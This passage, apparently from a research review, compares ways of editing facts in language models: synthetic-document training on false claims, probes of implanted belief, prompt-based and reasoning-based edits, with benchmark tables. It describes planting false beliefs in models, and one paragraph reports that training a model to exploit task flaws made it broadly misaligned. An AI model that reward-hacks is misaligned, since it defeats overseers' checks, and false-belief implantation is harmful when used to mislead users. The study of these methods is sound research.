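| A stricter probe can't detect that it is false | Mostly no | Mostly no | Only for the most plausible claims |

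For the stricter test, *Believe It or Not* implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 more claims without implanting them. The researchers trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out. With document training, the probes missed every false claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. They detected most of the other false claims, but that doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because a probe can also pick up quirks of the synthetic text.

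Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers gave a reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its beliefs, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world were much more fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted the success of the training fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures.

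All of these tests measure whether a model adopts the new claim, and none checks whether an unrelated belief stayed the same. A low score could even mean that the model's other beliefs were well preserved. For example, planets couldn't keep stable orbits under an inverse cube law, so a model that has retained its knowledge of the solar system has strong evidence against the law and should abandon it when someone points out the conflict. If the model defends the law instead, it might have lost some of that knowledge.

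### Documents change more than the fact

A bare claim about gravity doesn't specify whether the year is now shorter or some other mechanism keeps its length the same. A universe context can specify this, which helps with the problem of many possible worlds, but it also gives the model more to learn than the original fact.

In one of the study's synthetic conversations, an assistant explains that 450°F makes cakes rise rapidly and evenly within 45 minutes. Let B be "450°F is the standard temperature" and X be "a cake burns if it spends 45 minutes at 450°F". Suppose P(X|B) is 0.5 and P(X|not-B) is 0.98 before training. An edit that only raises P(B) to 0.95 should make P(X) equal to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.52. If the documents also lower P(X|B) to 0.05, P(X) falls to about 0.10.

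Modularity permits a change in P(X|B) if the input includes everything in the documents. A tester who treats only the bare fact as the input would count that change as damage. The documents also make success on distant tasks harder to interpret, because they may state a consequence that the model would otherwise have to infer. A better test would use consequences that no document mentions.

Variety in the documents matters for those tasks. Training on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for questions that required the model to use the claim elsewhere. The rank of the weight change seems to matter less. Rank-one additions to the weights also worked well after ten passes through the documents, though poorly after one. So the rank-one edits by Hase and colleagues may have failed to carry over to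 a person's occupation more because they were trained on a single sentence than because of their rank, although the two experiments used very different models.

Training on documents also differs from weighing evidence. When the researchers added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, belief weakened only in the egregious claims. Replacing well-known institutions with fictional ones, or removing them, had no clear effect. This kind of training raises belief in a claim largely regardless of who vouches for it, while a Bayesian reader would give very little weight to a document with such a notice. The training therefore doesn't supply the evidence that edit requests lack.

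### Neighbouring beliefs after document training

One side effect is that the model brings up the new topic too often. In *Believe It or Not*, a model was trained on favourable documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and in one example it mentioned the drug in advice about careers in health policy. The tags and web pages reduce this tendency, because the model learns to start on the topic when the tag appears, but they don't eliminate it. This test comes closer to measuring preservation, but it counts mentions of a topic and doesn't check whether other beliefs have changed.

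*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks at other beliefs directly. It describes document training on three egregious claims in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each claim, the test set included 20 statements that the claim makes more likely but not certain, their 20 negations, and 20 unrelated statements. A truth probe gave these average probabilities before and after training:

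| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Likely consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics varies by location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
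| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

If training changed only belief in the claim, R, and kept the conditionals, the probability of a consequence D would change by

(P(D|R) − P(D|not-R)) × (change in P(R)).

For the baking claim in the 3B model, this requires an average difference between the two conditionals of 0.27/0.53, or about 0.51, which is plausible. In the 8B model, the same consequences became slightly less probable even though the claim became much more probable. This doesn't fit modularity, because the consequences were supposed to be more likely given the claim. But nobody measured the conditionals before training, so we can't tell from the table which changes were correct.

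The probe readings are also incoherent. For two claims in the 8B model, the average reading fell for both the consequences and their negations, which is impossible if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Either the model's beliefs became less coherent or the probe measures something other than credence.

The unrelated statements mostly stayed the same in the 8B model but changed too in the 3B model. Training also made plain truths and falsehoods harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the gap between their average readings fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to the false content, but training on ordinary mathematics problems also lowered the gap, to 0.75. A comparison with synthetic documents about true facts would be needed to tell whether the false content or training itself caused the drop.

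*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) also found limits to how far document training spreads. Training on documents about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. The unchanged sentiment counts as good preservation only where the new information had no bearing on the question or task.

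Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents can undo an association that a model already has. A model that learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks sometimes starts to misbehave in other ways. They trained a model on documents that described such exploits as acceptable, and it passed tests of how deeply it believed this. But when later training taught it to exploit flaws, it still became more broadly misaligned. Documents that introduced a new association did steer the effects of later training. So passing these tests doesn't guarantee that documents have replaced an old association.

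### Stating the fact in the prompt

Stating a new fact in the prompt is like asking the model to suppose it for the sake of argument. The model can answer using its existing probabilities, conditional on that fact, without revising them. Once the statement is removed, the model answers every question as it did before, so the edit preserves all its beliefs outside the prompt.

This changes how to interpret the prompts that failed under challenge in *Believe It or Not*. The researchers told the model to answer according to common sense instead of what it had been taught, which amounts to telling it to drop the supposition. Giving up the claim was therefore the right response, although it also shows that the prompt hadn't changed what the model believed.

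Within the prompt, the method did well on RippleEdits, the benchmark of consequences that should follow an edit. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question and changed no weights. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. These are some of the LLaMA scores, in percent:

| Edits and test | ROME | Prompt |
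|---|---|---|
| Random, logical generalisation | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Random, relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Popular, logical generalisation | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Popular, relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |

The prompt method did better on both consequences and the subject's other facts, but too few prompt edits on GPT-2 and GPT-J passed the benchmark's filters for results to be reported. On LLaMA, 71% of the prompt method's failures were abstentions such as "unknown", compared with 45% of ROME's.

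The wording of the prompt may also affect which beliefs should stay fixed. Cohen and colleagues' template asks the model to imagine that something "would have been" the case. This suggests a world in which someone made the fact true, more than a discovery about the actual world, and what the model should believe about upstream facts can differ between the two.

A prompt can still disturb neighbouring facts while it is present. In the CounterFact+ tests, a false statement before the question made even unedited models less accurate on neighbouring facts. Some newer prompts therefore include examples of facts to keep, along with statements and paraphrases of the new fact. An earlier method learned to choose examples using a reward that measured only edit success, so it discarded the examples that protected neighbouring facts.

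Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added penalties for failing on paraphrases and for changing neighbouring answers. On Llama 3.2 3B, the share of neighbouring answers that stayed correct rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, and edit success rose from 87.1% to 91.1%. Success on paraphrases fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. A model that merely supposed the new fact would keep neighbouring answers correct without reminders, so even 63.4% is well short of that.

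### Training models to reason from an edited fact

In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason step by step from whatever edited fact it receives. They first train it on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. After training, a program searches a store of edits for the one closest to each question and adds it to the prompt, so new edits need no further training.

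On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, this method, which trains the model to use edits, kept 93.6% of neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit kept 67.9%, and IKE, a prompt method that uses examples, kept 52.2%. On zsRE, which tests random unrelated facts, IKE did best with 100%, followed by this method with 73.1% and AlphaEdit with 30.7%. The training may itself have changed some unrelated answers, whereas a prompt alone can't change answers when the edit isn't in it.

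Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, turn a prompt edit into a weight edit. They write a short story about the new fact, and the original model proposes old facts related to it. The model then writes questions that require combining the old facts with the new one. A copy of the model with the story in its prompt, the *teacher*, answers these questions. Another copy, the *student*, usually doesn't see the story and learns to match the teacher's probabilities:

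minimise D(P(answer | story, question), P′(answer | question)),

where D is relative entropy, P is the original model and P′ is the student.

They compared this with the same procedure using only direct questions about the new fact. The percentages below are for Qwen3 32B when it answered without reasoning aloud. The first three columns use realistic changes, such as a company's new chief executive, and the last uses deliberately false edits:

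| Method | Reworded question about the new fact | Multi-step questions | Neighbouring facts | Neighbouring facts, false edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 4.3 | 85.9 | 76.1 |
| Direct questions | 98.2 | 88.7 | 91.7 | 61.2 |
| Multi-step questions | 99.4 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |

The first two columns measure uptake and the last two measure preservation. Multi-step training improved the use of the new fact in both sets of edits, but it helped preserve neighbouring facts only when the edits were false. One possible reason is that multi-step questions make the model rehearse old facts alongside the new one. Training on false edits with direct questions doesn't include this rehearsal.

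Gao and colleagues score answers as right or wrong, but their training target could also be used to test uncertain consequences. The original model's probability for X with the story in its prompt can serve as an estimate of P(X|B). A tester could compare the edited model's probability with this estimate without building a separate Bayesian reasoner. The estimate would reflect the model's own background beliefs, but also any distortion the prompt causes, so a neighbouring belief that the story wrongly changed would count as correctly revised.
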